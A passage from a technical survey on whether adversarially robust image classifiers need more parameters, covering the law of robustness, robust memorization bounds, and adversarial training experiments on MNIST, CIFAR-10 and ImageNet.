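Their second theorem gives a bound that does not depend on p, the number of parameters. Even when n points in a unit ball are spread out as far as possible, neighbours are only about n^(−1/d) apart. Noise gives some neighbours different labels, so every function that fits the data below the noise level has a Lipschitz constant of order εn^(1/d) or more. This bound grows with n, but very slowly in high dimensions. For MNIST, n^(1/d) is 1.014, and raising it to 2 would take 2^784 images, or about 10^236. If the images vary in only about ten dimensions, n^(1/d)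 is about 3, but the theorem multiplies it by a constant below 1/700.

### Other loss functions

Most classifiers are trained with cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Das, Batra and Srivastava (2024), in *A direct proof of a unified law of robustness for Bregman divergence*, extended the law to a family of losses that includes both cross-entropy and squared error. Each loss in the family comes from a convex function φ:

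D(y, ŷ) = φ(y) − φ(ŷ) − ∇φ(ŷ) · (y − ŷ)

This is the height of φ at the label y above the tangent drawn at the prediction ŷ. With φ(y) = y², it equals (y − ŷ)². With φ(y) = Σ y_i log y_i, it equals cross-entropy when the label puts all its weight on one class.

For all these losses, and essentially no others, the best prediction is the average label for the input. The noise level is the expected loss of that prediction, so it depends only on the data. Das and colleagues subtract the noise level from a function's loss and split the result into a term that is never negative and several terms with mean zero. Only one mean-zero term involves the function's values at the sampled inputs. That term multiplies the label noise by ∇φ(f(x)), so they apply isoperimetry to ∇φ(f(x)) instead of f(x).

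The resulting bound is √(nd/p) divided by the number of classes and by the steepest slope of ∇φ. For cross-entropy, that slope is 1 divided by the smallest probability the network predicts. With ten classes and predicted probabilities as low as 0.001, the divisor is 10,000. For MNIST at p = n, √(nd/p) is 28, so the bound is only about 0.003. Das and colleagues derive a stronger version specifically for cross-entropy, but it still requires every label to have some minimum probability for every input. Giving a tenth of the images one of ten labels at random meets this condition, because each label then has a probability of at least 1%. A carefully labelled dataset that includes a clear photograph of a ship does not meet it, because the other labels have almost no probability for that image.

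### Distance to the decision boundary

Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by ten leaves its answers unchanged but makes its Lipschitz constant ten times as large. *The Price of Robustness* therefore uses class stability (S), the average distance from an input to the nearest input that the classifier labels differently.

The main theorem covers a finite set of two-class classifiers. The logarithm of the number of classifiers takes the place of p and must be at least n. Let R be the lowest expected error rate of any classifier in the set. For isoperimetric inputs and large enough n, with high probability every classifier whose training error rate is R − ε or less satisfies

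S < max{ (3C/ε) · √(cp/(nd)), √( (8c/d) · log(6C/ε) ) }

where C is a fixed number and c comes from the isoperimetry condition. If p is about n, then S is at most of order 1/√d. An S of order 1 requires p of order nd, the same number as in Bubeck and Sellke's law.

The proof uses the distance to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. This distance has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so under isoperimetry nearly all inputs are about S away from the boundary. Among inputs at least S/2 away, the classifier's output can change from −1 to +1 only over a distance of S/2 or more. On these inputs, the classifier therefore behaves like a function with a Lipschitz constant of 4/S, and the earlier argument applies.

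Isoperimetry also restricts which classifiers can have a large S. On the unit sphere in 784 dimensions, the average distance to the equator is only about 0.03, and no network, however large, can divide the sphere into two equal classes with a boundary much further from most points. S can be of order 1 only if the classifier gives nearly all inputs in a cluster the same label, except in small regions around the mislabelled training points. The result is therefore about the network size needed to fit label noise robustly inside clusters. Applying it to data with several clusters requires an extension to mixtures, which *The Price of Robustness* calls straightforward but does not write out.

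Continuous parameters cause a further difficulty, because rounding them can change a classifier completely. The scores 0.001 · tanh(x) and −0.001 · tanh(x) have almost the same parameter but opposite signs at every x except zero. For networks with continuous parameters, the theorem instead limits the average size of the score divided by its Lipschitz constant. This ratio doesn't change when the scores are rescaled, and it is never larger than S. But limiting the ratio doesn't limit S, because a score that is very steep in some unimportant place can have a small ratio and a large S. The finite theorem still covers networks as computers store them. With p parameters of 32 bits each, the natural logarithm of the number of possible networks is at most about 22p.

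In the accompanying experiments, the researchers trained fully connected networks on MNIST or CIFAR-10 to at least 99% training accuracy, with five random seeds. The networks had four or eight hidden layers, each 128 to 2,048 neurons wide. To estimate S, the researchers attacked test images with ℓ2 budgets from 0.01 to 2 and averaged the smallest changes that worked.

On CIFAR-10, S rose with width and then levelled off at both depths. The four-layer networks had between 0.44 million and 19 million weights, a range over which the theorem's upper limit on S rises by a factor of 6.5. All of them had fewer weights than nd, which is 154 million. S also tended to rise with width in convolutional networks with widths from 128 to 1,024. The fully connected networks reached only about 50% test accuracy.

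On MNIST, S rose steadily with width in the four-layer networks but fell at first in the eight-layer ones. The narrow networks had needed up to seven passes through the training data to reach 99% accuracy, while the widest had needed only two. Longer training with cross-entropy keeps pushing the decision boundary away from the data. When networks of all widths were trained for seven passes, S rose with width throughout. None of these networks had adversarial training, so the experiments measure how robust ordinary training makes a network of each size, not how large a robust network has to be.

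Another experiment used Gaussian inputs in 784 dimensions. When the variance was small, S rose with network width and then levelled off. With larger variances, S eventually fell as width increased. *The Price of Robustness* links the fall to weaker concentration, but the theorem does not predict it. Multiplying every input by ten multiplies both S and √c by ten, so the limit on S stays the same relative to the scale of the data. The training or the measurement is a more likely cause.

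### Other kinds of smoothness, and depth

Not every kind of smoothness requires a larger network. One measure of smoothness for a two-layer ReLU network is the Barron norm, which is roughly the sum, over all neurons, of the output weight's size times the length of the incoming weight vector. Bubeck and Sellke cite a proof that a network can have nearly the smallest possible Barron norm with nearly the fewest possible neurons.

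The Barron norm adds up the slopes of all the neurons, while the Lipschitz constant is the network's steepest slope. In the network with one neuron per training point, each neuron contributes 10 to the sum, so the sum is 600,000 for 60,000 points. The Lipschitz constant is still 10, because no two neurons are active at the same input. Extra neurons help spread out the slopes, which lowers the steepest slope but not the sum.

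The law would not hold for the average slope either. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit noisy labels with an exponentially small average squared slope by being flat everywhere except close to the training points.

When a network's weights are limited only in size, depth weakens Bubeck and Sellke's bound to √(nd/p) divided by the square root of the number of layers, which would seem to favour deep networks over wide ones. If the maximum factors by which the layers can stretch their inputs multiply to at most B, log B replaces the number of layers, and depth hardly matters as long as B is moderate.

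*A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks* limits the sum of the absolute weights entering each neuron. Its lower bound falls exponentially with the number of layers, and for ℓ∞ attacks it depends only logarithmically on d. The bound allows deep networks to be smooth, but does not prove that they are.

### Robust accuracy on new data

The law relates a network's training error to its Lipschitz constant, which is its steepest slope anywhere. Experiments usually report robust accuracy on new images instead, and Bubeck and Sellke call the relationship between this and the law's quantities an open problem. To compare their law with experiments, they assume that a network with high robust accuracy also has a low training error and a small Lipschitz constant. Neither has to be true. For example, a robust network may have steep slopes only far from real images. Conversely, a low training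 error and a small Lipschitz constant don't guarantee high robust accuracy. Bubeck and Sellke's smooth lookup tables fit every training label but not new images.

More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, proved a link for squared error. An attack of size r changes the output by at most Lr, so the training error under attack is at most (√(training error) + Lr)². On new data, the expected error under attack is at least the noise level σ², since no predictor can do better even without an attack. For a function with a training error of σ² − ε, the gap between the two is therefore at least

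σ² − ( √(σ² − ε) + Lr )²

With a tenth of the labels flipped, σ² is 0.36. Under attacks of size 0.1, a function that fits these labels perfectly has a gap of at least 0.32 if L = 2, but only at least 0.11 if L = 5. The guarantee is strongest for the smoothest functions, so a large gap here is not a sign of vulnerability. The gap comes from label noise, which raises even the best predictor's error on new data.

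More and colleagues then turned the gap into a lower bound on L. For all smooth functions together, they obtained n^(1/d), as Wu and colleagues had. For functions with a small expected loss under attack, they obtained a bound that also depends on r, which they interpret as a change in the order of the law. But this bound weakens as r grows, and the stronger version with r = 0 applies to the same functions. The bound is also uninformative unless n^(1/d) exceeds a constant multiple of 1/ε, which requires n to grow exponentially with d.

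None of these bounds contains p, so they don't show whether a small network must have low robust accuracy. The analysis by More and colleagues covers only squared error, and they ran no experiments.

The law for classifiers comes closer to answering this, because S is an average over new inputs. An input can withstand every attack of size r only if it is at least r from the boundary, and at most a fraction S/r of inputs can be that far away. For example, a classifier with S = 0.1 has a robust accuracy of at most 20% against attacks of size 0.5. Combined with the limit on S, this means a classifier that fits label noise with far fewer than nd parameters will have low robust accuracy on new data against attacks much larger than √(p/(nd)). The theorem does not give the value of C, so it cannot predict the robust accuracy of a particular network.

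Smoothness can also require more data. Wu and colleagues proved that for any method that always returns a function with Lipschitz constant L, there is a distribution on which it needs at least (4L)^d/2 training examples. With fewer, its expected test error is at least 0.25 above the noise level. This is a worst-case bound, and real images are presumably much easier to learn.

### Stopping at the noise level

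Bubeck and Sellke point out that one could avoid the law by stopping training when the training error reaches the noise level, because the law gives no bound when ε is zero.

Suppose the inputs form two clusters, separated by a flat gap of width 1, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. A function that equals 0.8 on one cluster and −0.8 on the other, and changes steadily across the gap, has a Lipschitz constant of 1.6. Its expected squared error is 0.36, exactly the noise level. It takes only d + 1 parameters, however large n is, and its sign is correct even for the mislabelled examples. A function would need about nd parameters only if it also had to fit the wrong labels.

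Bubeck and Sellke cite experiments by Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter as confirmation. In these experiments, continued adversarial training can keep lowering the robust training loss while robust performance on new data gets worse. This fits the theory, but nobody knows the exact noise level of a real dataset, so it's hard to tell whether the decline begins where the theory predicts. Stopping at the right error also doesn't guarantee a smooth function, because a network could reach the same error by fitting some of the noise and missing some of the true pattern.

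*A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (Paleka and Sanyal, 2022) studies how fitting wrong labels affects a classifier's robustness on new inputs. Suppose each label is wrong with probability η, and M balls of radius r/2 are enough to cover the region containing the data. If n is at least (8M/η) · log(2M/δ), then with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits all the labels, however many parameters it has, is vulnerable to attacks of size r on at least a quarter of new inputs. This happens because, with that much data, many of the balls contain a mislabelled training point, and all other inputs in the same ball are within r of it.

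The number of examples required can be enormous, because covering the unit cube in 784 dimensions for ℓ∞ attacks of size 0.1 takes about 10^784 balls. Far fewer are needed if the data are concentrated. If half of the data lie in a cube of side r, a single mislabelled point in that cube makes that entire half vulnerable to attack, and on the order of 1/η examples are enough.

Without such concentration, a classifier can fit many noisy labels and remain robust. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere, Paleka and Sanyal proved that some classifier fits 1.01^d noisy labels (about 19 trillion when d = 3,072) while attacks of size below 1/4 succeed on only a vanishing fraction of new inputs. This classifier gives the correct label everywhere except in a tiny region around each mislabelled point.

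Trained networks do much worse. Paleka and Sanyal point to earlier experiments in which label noise made networks far more vulnerable with only 50,000 MNIST images. They suggest that the cause is the shape of the regions around mislabelled points, and illustrate this with data on a line in a plane. If a classifier mislabels only a tiny interval around each mislabelled point, few other points on the line are at risk. But if each region is T-shaped, narrow on the line and wide just above it, an attacker can reach the wide part from many correctly labelled points by moving slightly off the line.

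They conjecture that networks with one hidden layer of k neurons have this weakness in general. For some distribution, any such network that fits a training set of poly(k, d)/η examples, including the noisy labels, would be vulnerable on a constant fraction of new inputs. If this is true, fitting more noisy data without becoming vulnerable requires a wider network.

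## Do networks need extra parameters when the labels contain no noise?

The universal law depends on label noise, but other theorems do not. These theorems concern whether a network of a given size can compute enough different functions to give the right label everywhere within an attacker's reach.

### Robustly fitting any labels

Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019) proved in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* that a network design has a VC dimension of at least about nd/2 if it can robustly memorize any n points more than 2r apart from each other, with any labels.

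The proof uses nd/2 points that the network must be able to label in every possible way. The points form n/2 clusters, spaced 6r apart along a line. Each cluster has a centre c and d points c + s·e_j, where s is a very small distance and e_j is the unit vector along axis j.

Each point in a cluster can be given any label y_j of +1 or −1. The plane through c perpendicular to (y_1, …, y_d) separates the two labels, because the dot product of this vector with s·e_j is s·y_j. If s is small enough, a ball of radius r on one side of the plane can contain all the points labelled +1, and another ball of radius r on the other side can contain all those labelled −1, because the surface of a ball is almost flat at scales far below its radius.

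There are two balls per cluster, so n in total, and none overlap. The network must be able to robustly memorize the dataset formed by their centres. When it does, it correctly labels every point inside the balls, including all nd/2 cluster points.

For 10,000 points in 784 dimensions, the VC dimension must therefore be at least 3.9 million. Ordinary memorization requires a much smaller VC dimension. Gao and colleagues point to a four-layer network with about n parameters and a VC dimension of order n log n.

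The number of parameters this requires depends on depth, because the VC dimension of a ReLU network can grow with the number of parameters times the number of layers. With a fixed number of layers, robust memorization takes about nd parameters, up to logarithmic factors. Vardi and colleagues proved that ordinary memorization with L layers takes about n/L. If depth is unlimited, the VC argument gives a lower bound of only about √(nd) parameters for robust memorization, or 2,800 in this example, compared with about √n, or 100, for ordinary memorization.

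The universal law also requires about nd parameters for a smooth fit. This agreement is expected, because a network design that can fit every labelling can also fit labels chosen by coin flips. None of the labels here is wrong, but most of the labellings have no more pattern than noise does. Labels of real photographs do follow patterns, and the theorem doesn't show that fitting them robustly takes nd parameters.

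### How the cost grows with the size of the attack

Gao and colleagues' condition allows balls that almost touch, which is the hardest case. Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, measured how the cost changes with the robustness ratio:

ρ = r / (half the smallest distance between two training points with different labels)

At ρ = 0 the task is ordinary memorization. At ρ = 1 two balls with different labels touch, and no continuous function can fit both. Only the ratio ρ matters, because rescaling the inputs changes r and the distances by the same factor. Some papers divide r by the full distance instead of half of it, which makes their ratios half as large.

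Kim and colleagues count every weight and bias, including those equal to zero. They proved that robustly memorizing every dataset of n points takes a number of parameters of at least order

(ρ² · min(n, d) + 1) · d + min( 1/√(1 − ρ²), √d ) · √n

The first term comes from the width of the first layer, and the second comes from a refinement of the VC argument. The second term reaches √(nd) only when ρ is at least √(1 − 1/d), which is 0.9994 in 784 dimensions. At ρ = 0.9, it is 2.3 times √n.

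They also constructed networks that do the job, with a different size in each of three ranges of ρ:

- up to 1/(5n√d), about √n parameters
- from there to 1/(5√d), about n · d^(1/4) · ρ^(1/2) parameters
- above 1/(5√d), about n · d² · ρ⁴ parameters

The counts in the table leave out constants, logarithms, and the roughly d parameters needed for the connections to the input. For 10,000 points in 784 dimensions, the ranges meet at ρ = 7.1 × 10⁻⁷ and ρ = 0.0071.

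| Robustness ratio ρ | Parameters needed | Parameters that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 × 10⁻⁷ | 880 | 880 |
| 0.0001 | 880 | 1,300 |
| 0.007 | 910 | 5,200 |
| 0.1 | 7,000 | 615,000 |
| 0.5 | 155,000 | 384 million |
| close to 1 | 618,000 | 6.1 billion |

For the smallest attacks, robustness requires no extra parameters. The network projects the inputs to about log n dimensions, divides that space into a grid, numbers the cells, and uses the construction of Vardi and colleagues to memorize the label for each number. This is robust if the ball of possible attacks around each input fits inside a cell. Projection shrinks the distances between points by a factor of about √d but may leave the attack as large as before, which explains the √d in the threshold. The threshold also contains a factor of n because a single position of the grid has to keep all n balls away from the cell walls.

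For somewhat larger attacks, no single grid position works for all the points. Kim and colleagues therefore split them into groups of about 1/(ρ√d) points and shift the grid for each group. There are about nρ√d groups, and each needs about the square root of its size in parameters, for a total of about n · d^(1/4) · ρ^(1/2).

However, these networks can make errors near the cell walls. Kim and colleagues can make the errors as rare as they like among random changes within each ball, but an attacker would look for exactly the inputs that cause them. Replacing some ReLUs with neurons that jump from 0 to 1 removes the errors. With ReLUs alone, the best error-free construction that Kim and colleagues cite for this range is from *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization* (Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2025). It takes about n parameters, which at ρ = 0.0001 is about 10,000 instead of 1,300.

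The attacks against which robustness needs no extra parameters are too small to matter for images. Suppose the closest two images with different labels are 2 apart, so that ρ equals r. Changing one pixel by one of 255 grey levels is an attack of size 0.004, about 5,500 times the largest size that needs no extra parameters. Changing every pixel by one level is an attack of size 0.11. At that size, the table shows that the necessary number of parameters is about eight times the number for ordinary memorization.

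At larger ratios, the two columns are far apart, so the number of parameters needed is unknown. Part of the gap depends on which parameters are counted. In *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) counted only non-zero weights and proved that about nd of them are enough for any ρ below 1/2. That is 7.8 million in this example, far below the 384 million in the table. Their network is extremely wide, but most of its connections are missing. When d is roughly n or larger, Kim and colleagues found upper and lower bounds that match at every ratio, up to logarithmic factors.

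### How wide the first layer has to be

Width is better understood than the number of parameters. Kim and colleagues proved that for some datasets the first hidden layer needs at least ρ² · min(n − 1, d) neurons. When n is larger than d, the networks they construct match this width up to logarithmic factors for every ratio ρ.

The proof uses a simple dataset in which the origin has one label and the d unit vectors along the axes have the other. The distance between the two classes is 1, so the attack has size ρ/2.

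A first layer with w neurons computes w weighted sums of the input, so these sums do not change when the input moves in the remaining d − w directions. Each unit vector therefore has a visible part, which changes the weighted sums, and an invisible part, which does not. If the visible part of some unit vector were shorter than ρ, an attacker could move that vector and the origin towards each other by less than ρ/2 each and make their weighted sums identical. The network would then give both the same answer, so every visible part must have length at least ρ. The squared lengths of the d visible parts add up to at most w, so the smallest squared length is at most w/d. Hence ρ² ≤ w/d, or w ≥ ρ²d.

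In 784 dimensions, a single neuron that sums all the coordinates can separate the two classes only for ratios below 1/√784, or about 0.036. A ratio of 0.5 requires at least 196 neurons, and 0.9 requires at least 636. The labels contain no noise or arbitrary choices, so this is the clearest proof that robustness alone can require a wider network.

The network doesn't necessarily need many non-zero weights. It can classify this dataset by checking whether the largest coordinate is above 1/2, which works for every ratio below 1. Its first layer needs 784 neurons, but each has only one non-zero weight. The result also requires the points to be spread over all d dimensions. If a dataset lies in a known flat subspace of 20 dimensions, 20 weighted sums preserve all the distances within it.

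The requirement is stricter for ℓ∞ attacks. Yu, Gao and Zhang (2024) proved in *Optimal Robust Memorization with ReLU Neural Networks* that a width of at least d is necessary at high ratios when n is larger than d. Kim and colleagues extended this to every ratio above 1/2, showing that the first layer needs at least min(n − 1, d) neurons.

For small attacks, narrow networks are enough. Egosi and colleagues proved that a network of width w, between 7 and d + 5, can robustly memorize any dataset for ℓ2 ratios up to about

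0.15 · n^(−2/(w − 6)) / √d

after conversion to the definition of ρ above. With n = 10,000, d = 784 and w = 14, this is 0.0005. At this width, 16 times as much data halves the ratio that the theorem guarantees. To keep the ratio fixed as n grows, the width only has to grow with the logarithm of n.

They also proved that logarithmic growth is necessary, but the constant makes this bound very weak. For 10,000 points, it rules out only widths of 1 and 2. The narrow networks also have a depth of order n · w · log w, which is about half a million layers for w = 14, so we can't infer from the theorem how wide a network of ordinary depth has to be.

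### Robust accuracy on new inputs

A network that robustly memorizes its training set may still fail on new inputs. Li and colleagues found that a network may need a number of parameters exponential in d to have high robust accuracy over a whole distribution, even when a straight boundary separates the two classes.

In their construction, the first d − 1 coordinates of each input form a position on a regular grid. The last coordinate is 1/2 plus or minus a tiny amount, and the sign gives the label. The signs can form any pattern over the grid. A linear classifier classifies every input correctly by checking whether the last coordinate is above 1/2.

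An attacker can set the last coordinate to exactly 1/2 with a tiny change. This leaves only the grid position as information, so a robust classifier has to label almost every position correctly. With a spacing of 0.2 and d = 784, there are 5⁷⁸³ positions, or about 10⁵⁴⁷. Li and colleagues' bound implies that for some patterns, a network with more than 90% robust accuracy on evenly distributed inputs needs on the order of 10⁹¹ parameters. This holds however small the attack is, because the amount added to the last coordinate can be even smaller. It also holds for any other model whose VC dimension is at most a fixed power of its number of parameters.

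A lack of data would be an obstacle long before the lack of parameters that this bound describes. If the pattern is random, the labels of some positions can't be used to predict the labels of others, so no realistic training set could teach a network of any size to be robust. The construction also requires a distribution that gives every grid position a fair share of the probability, whereas photographs occupy only a tiny part of the space of possible images. Many features also distinguish a cat from a dog.

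Li and colleagues therefore also considered data on a curved surface with D dimensions, where D is much smaller than d. The number of parameters that is enough is then exponential in D, up to a factor of log d in the exponent, and no longer in d. Their lower bound is of order

( 2a · √(d/D) )^(−D/2)

where 2a is the smallest ℓ∞ distance between the classes.

D is probably small for images. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) gives two estimates of the dimension of the natural images in each CIFAR-10 class, about 10 and about 20, though the images lie in a 3,072-dimensional space. Li and colleagues cite an estimate of about 10 for MNIST.

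With D = 10, d = 784 and classes 0.05 apart, the lower bound is only about 59 parameters, ignoring constants. With classes 0.2 apart, it falls below 1. The upper bound for classes 0.05 apart and attacks half the maximum size is around 10²²³ parameters, if the constant hidden in its exponent is 1. The true requirement could be anywhere between these bounds, so the theory doesn't show that real images require an enormous network.

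Li and colleagues' low-dimensional upper bound also covers only attacks that stay on the surface. An attacker can change pixels in any direction, so a robust network must give correct answers near natural images in all of them. The directions off the surface matter because, according to *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, the images that a standard network confidently assigns to one CIFAR-10 class fill about 3,060 dimensions by one estimate and at least 500 by another. Most of these images look nothing like the class to a person.

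### Simple classifiers that rely on fragile clues

In the grid example, the last coordinate makes classification easy, but the attacker can erase it. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) used the same idea earlier to show that a simple classifier can be perfectly accurate on a task where every robust classifier is complex.

In his main example, each input is a string z of zeros and ones plus one extra coordinate. The label is g(z), where g is extremely hard to compute. The extra coordinate equals the label multiplied by the attack size, so a classifier that reads it is always right. An attacker can erase this coordinate, so a robust classifier has to compute g(z) from z. If g is a random function, no classifier that runs in less than exponential time does noticeably better than guessing under this attack.

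Nakkiran measures running time here rather than parameter count, and calls such a function "unlikely to appear in Nature". He suggests a milder version in which g is too hard to compute only for networks up to a certain size. Larger networks could then be robust, but smaller ones could be accurate only by relying on the extra coordinate. The construction does not show whether photographs contain clues like this, which has to be tested empirically.

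In another of his examples, robustness needs only a little extra complexity. Each coordinate of the input equals the label, +1 or −1, with probability 0.51, and the opposite with probability 0.49. When there are many coordinates, adding them up gives a very accurate linear classifier. With 100,000 coordinates, the sum is typically about 2,000 in the direction of the label, with a standard deviation of about 316. But an attacker who changes every coordinate by 0.5 can move the sum by 50,000.

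Nakkiran proved that no linear classifier is robust on these data, and that those that add up a subset of the coordinates must trade accuracy for robustness. A classifier that uses one coordinate is 51% accurate with or without the attack. Using three coordinates raises clean accuracy to 51.5% but lowers robust accuracy to 13%, because the classifier withstands the attack only when all three coordinates are right. Rounding each coordinate to +1 or −1 before adding them up removes this trade-off completely.

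Nakkiran uses the example to argue that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness seen in practice may come from the kind of classifier rather than the task. People easily recognize slightly altered images, so he assumes that robust image classifiers exist. But the example compares linear classifiers with non-linear ones, and even a small neural network is non-linear and could do the rounding.

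### Limited data and computing time

Even if a robust network of a certain size exists, training may not find it. Yu and colleagues proved that finding a robust memorizer is NP-hard for certain simple network structures, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case.

Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, proved that robustness doesn't require more training examples in the worst case. For any kind of attack and any class of two-label classifiers in which some member is perfectly robust, the number of examples needed is proportional to the VC dimension divided by the acceptable error rate, just as in ordinary learning. If no member of the class is perfectly robust, the guarantee is relative to the best one, so it doesn't ensure robustness when the class is too small to contain a robust classifier.

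To learn from so few examples, the learner may have to return something more complex than any classifier in the class. Hanneke and Shaeiri cite a class with a VC dimension of only 1 for which every learner that returns a single member of the class can fail. Their method draws many random subsets of the training data, keeping each example with probability 1/2, and finds the member of the class with the fewest robust errors on each subset. The final classifier takes a majority vote of these members at each input. Hanneke and Shaeiri compare this vote to overparametrization, since it also adds capacity, but note that the two are not formally equivalent. The theorem is about the number of examples needed, and it assumes that the learner can find the most robust member of the class for each subset, which may be very hard in practice.

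Garg, Jha and colleagues (2022) used tools from cryptography in *Overparameterization from Computational Constraints* to prove that limited computing time can also make a larger model necessary. They measure a model's size by the number of bits needed to store it after training. In their construction, each input contains a random message and an encoded copy of it. The encoding can survive many errors, but part of a secret string, Q, hides it. The label depends on the message and on part of another secret string, P.

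A model that classifies unaltered inputs can read the message directly, so it only has to store P. If an attacker alters the message, the model also needs Q to recover it from the encoded copy. P and Q each come from their own short random seed. A learner with unlimited time could find the two seeds and store only those, but in a realistic amount of time it cannot distinguish P and Q from truly random strings, so it has to store them in full.

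Q can be much longer than P. For example, suppose each seed has 1,000 bits, P has a million and Q has a billion. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a fast learner then needs a model of about a million bits to classify unaltered inputs, and about a billion bits to be robust. A learner with unlimited time can do both with about 2,000 bits. Like most of modern cryptography, the proof assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

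Limiting the attacker's computing time has the opposite effect. Garg and colleagues constructed another task in which each input contains its label and a digital signature for that label. A model with a constant number of parameters can be robust if the attacker has too little time to forge a signature for the wrong label. If the attacker has unlimited time, a robust model has to store a long secret string. Ordinary images don't contain signatures or encrypted copies of themselves, and Garg and colleagues leave open whether computing limits increase the size of robust models for real-world problems.

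## Do adversarially trained networks have to be larger in practice?

The theorems cover worst-case datasets and specially constructed tasks, so they don't establish how large a robust network has to be for handwritten digits or photographs. Researchers investigate this by training networks of several sizes on the same data and attacking them.

### The first experiments

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied adversarial training to ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Mądry and colleagues credit them with observing that capacity matters for adversarial training, and a year later tested this more systematically on MNIST. They started with a tiny convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image. It had a layer of 2 filters, a layer of 4 filters and then a fully connected layer of 64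 neurons, and they kept doubling all three numbers. Nearly all the parameters are in the connections to the fully connected layer, so each doubling roughly quadruples the total.

| Filters in the two convolutional layers | Neurons in the fully connected layer | Weights into that layer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | 64 | 13,000 |
| 4 and 8 | 128 | 50,000 |
| 8 and 16 | 256 | 200,000 |
| 16 and 32 | 512 | 800,000 |
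| 32 and 64 | 1,024 | 3.2 million |

They trained networks of each size in three ways: on unaltered digits, on digits altered by a single-step attack, and on digits altered by PGD. Both attacks had an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3.

With PGD training, the small networks gave the same answer for every image, although networks of the same size could learn to classify unaltered digits accurately. Robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters, and reached about 95% at 3 million. The last figure depends on the attack. The largest network in the table had a robust accuracy of 93.2% against a single 40-step run of PGD, but 89.3% against 100 steps with 20 random starting points per image.

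Mądry and colleagues attribute this to the more complicated decision boundary that robustness requires. A network too small to represent that boundary loses accuracy on ordinary digits while gaining some robustness. For example, a network that always answers "7" is right for about a tenth of the digits, and no attack can change its answer. But the experiment shows only that training failed at these sizes, so a robust small network might still exist.

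Increasing a network's size was not enough to make it robust without the right training. Among networks trained on unaltered digits, the larger ones withstood single-step attacks better, especially when the perturbation budget was small. Networks trained on single-step attacks at the full budget had no robustness to PGD.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues compared a standard residual network (ResNet) with a version whose layers were ten times wider. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 8 of 255 levels. With PGD training, the loss under attack fell as capacity rose, but the wide network's robust accuracy was still only 45.8%. They expected larger networks to do better.

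Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, tested deeper networks on ImageNet. Robust accuracy rose from 42.2% with 152 layers to 46.7% with 638. Going from 152 to 338 layers added 2.4 points, whereas the same change added only 0.5 points to the clean accuracy of normally trained networks. They concluded that networks usually considered deep are still too shallow for adversarial training. The attack budget was large, at 16/255, but the attacker had to make the network choose a randomly chosen wrong class. This is harder than causing any mistake, so these percentages aren't directly comparable with most later ones.

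The choice of training images affected robust accuracy more than the network's depth did. A 152-layer network reached 20.9% robust accuracy when trained on a mixture of clean and attacked images, and 39.2% when trained on attacked images alone. This gain was four times as large as the gain from making the network four times as deep.

Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) trained more than 150 networks, mostly on CIFAR-10, for *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*. With their basic settings, increasing the number of parameters from 36 million to 186 million raised robust accuracy from 50.8% to 52.9%. Giving the smaller network 500,000 extra images helped more, raising its robust accuracy to 58.4%.

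### How well does the universal law predict these results?

Bubeck and Sellke compared the MNIST results with their law. With d = 784, the law requires about 47 million parameters for a smooth fit, roughly fifteen times the network's 3 million. But images of digits vary in far fewer ways than 784 separate pixels could, so Bubeck and Sellke replaced d with an effective dimension between 15 and 150 and predicted 10⁶ to 10⁷ parameters.

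They compare their prediction with the range from 2 × 10⁵ parameters, where robust accuracy jumped, to 3 × 10⁶, where it reached about 95%. They consider their prediction far more accurate than the 6 × 10⁴ parameters given by the rule that n equations need n unknowns, but they call the comparison "highly speculative".

How well the prediction matches the observations depends on which observed number we use. The jump happened at about three times n and about a fifth of the lowest predicted number, so it is slightly closer to the old rule than to the predicted range. The 3-million-parameter network is within that range, but accuracy rose gradually up to that size, so the results don't show a threshold there.

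The effective dimension is also uncertain. Bubeck and Sellke cite estimates of slightly more than 10 for MNIST and about 40 for ImageNet. They allow for larger values because data on a small curved surface can behave as if the surface had more dimensions. For ImageNet, they guess that the effective dimension is about a hundredth of the 200,000 or so values in each image, and predict that a robust network needs 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters. The robust ImageNet networks of the time had between 10⁸ and 10⁹. But with the cited estimate of 40, the prediction would be 560 million parameters (40 times ImageNet's 14 million images), which is within that range.

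MNIST also has almost no label noise, and the law gives no bound without it. Bubeck and Sellke propose treating the difficult part of the task as noise, with a level of a couple of percent, but they leave the factor ε/σ out of their prediction. The number of parameters needed for a Lipschitz constant of 1 is (ε/σ)² · nd. With a noise level of 0.02 and a perfect fit, (ε/σ)² is also 0.02, and the prediction falls to between 2 × 10⁴ and 2 × 10⁵. This range just reaches the jump, whereas the range without the factor includes the 95% point.

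The comparison also applies a law about ℓ2 distance and training error to ℓ∞ attacks on test images. Bubeck and Sellke believe a version of the law holds for ℓ∞ but do not prove it.

The agreement is therefore weak evidence for the law. Unlike other reasons to expect larger networks to be more robust, the law implies that the number of parameters needed grows in proportion to n and d. The MNIST experiment varied only the size of the network. A better test would be to train on 6,000 digits and then on 60,000, and check whether the jump moves to networks with ten times as many parameters.

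The CIFAR-10 results also weaken Bubeck and Sellke's suggestion that robust ImageNet networks may not exist yet simply because today's networks are a hundred times too small. For CIFAR-10, nd is only 154 million, even with the full dimension. Gowal and colleagues' largest network exceeds that, with 267 million parameters, but its robust accuracy without extra images was only 57.2%, even with all their improvements to the training. This doesn't contradict the law, which gives a necessary number of parameters, not a sufficient one.

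### Separating size from data and computing power

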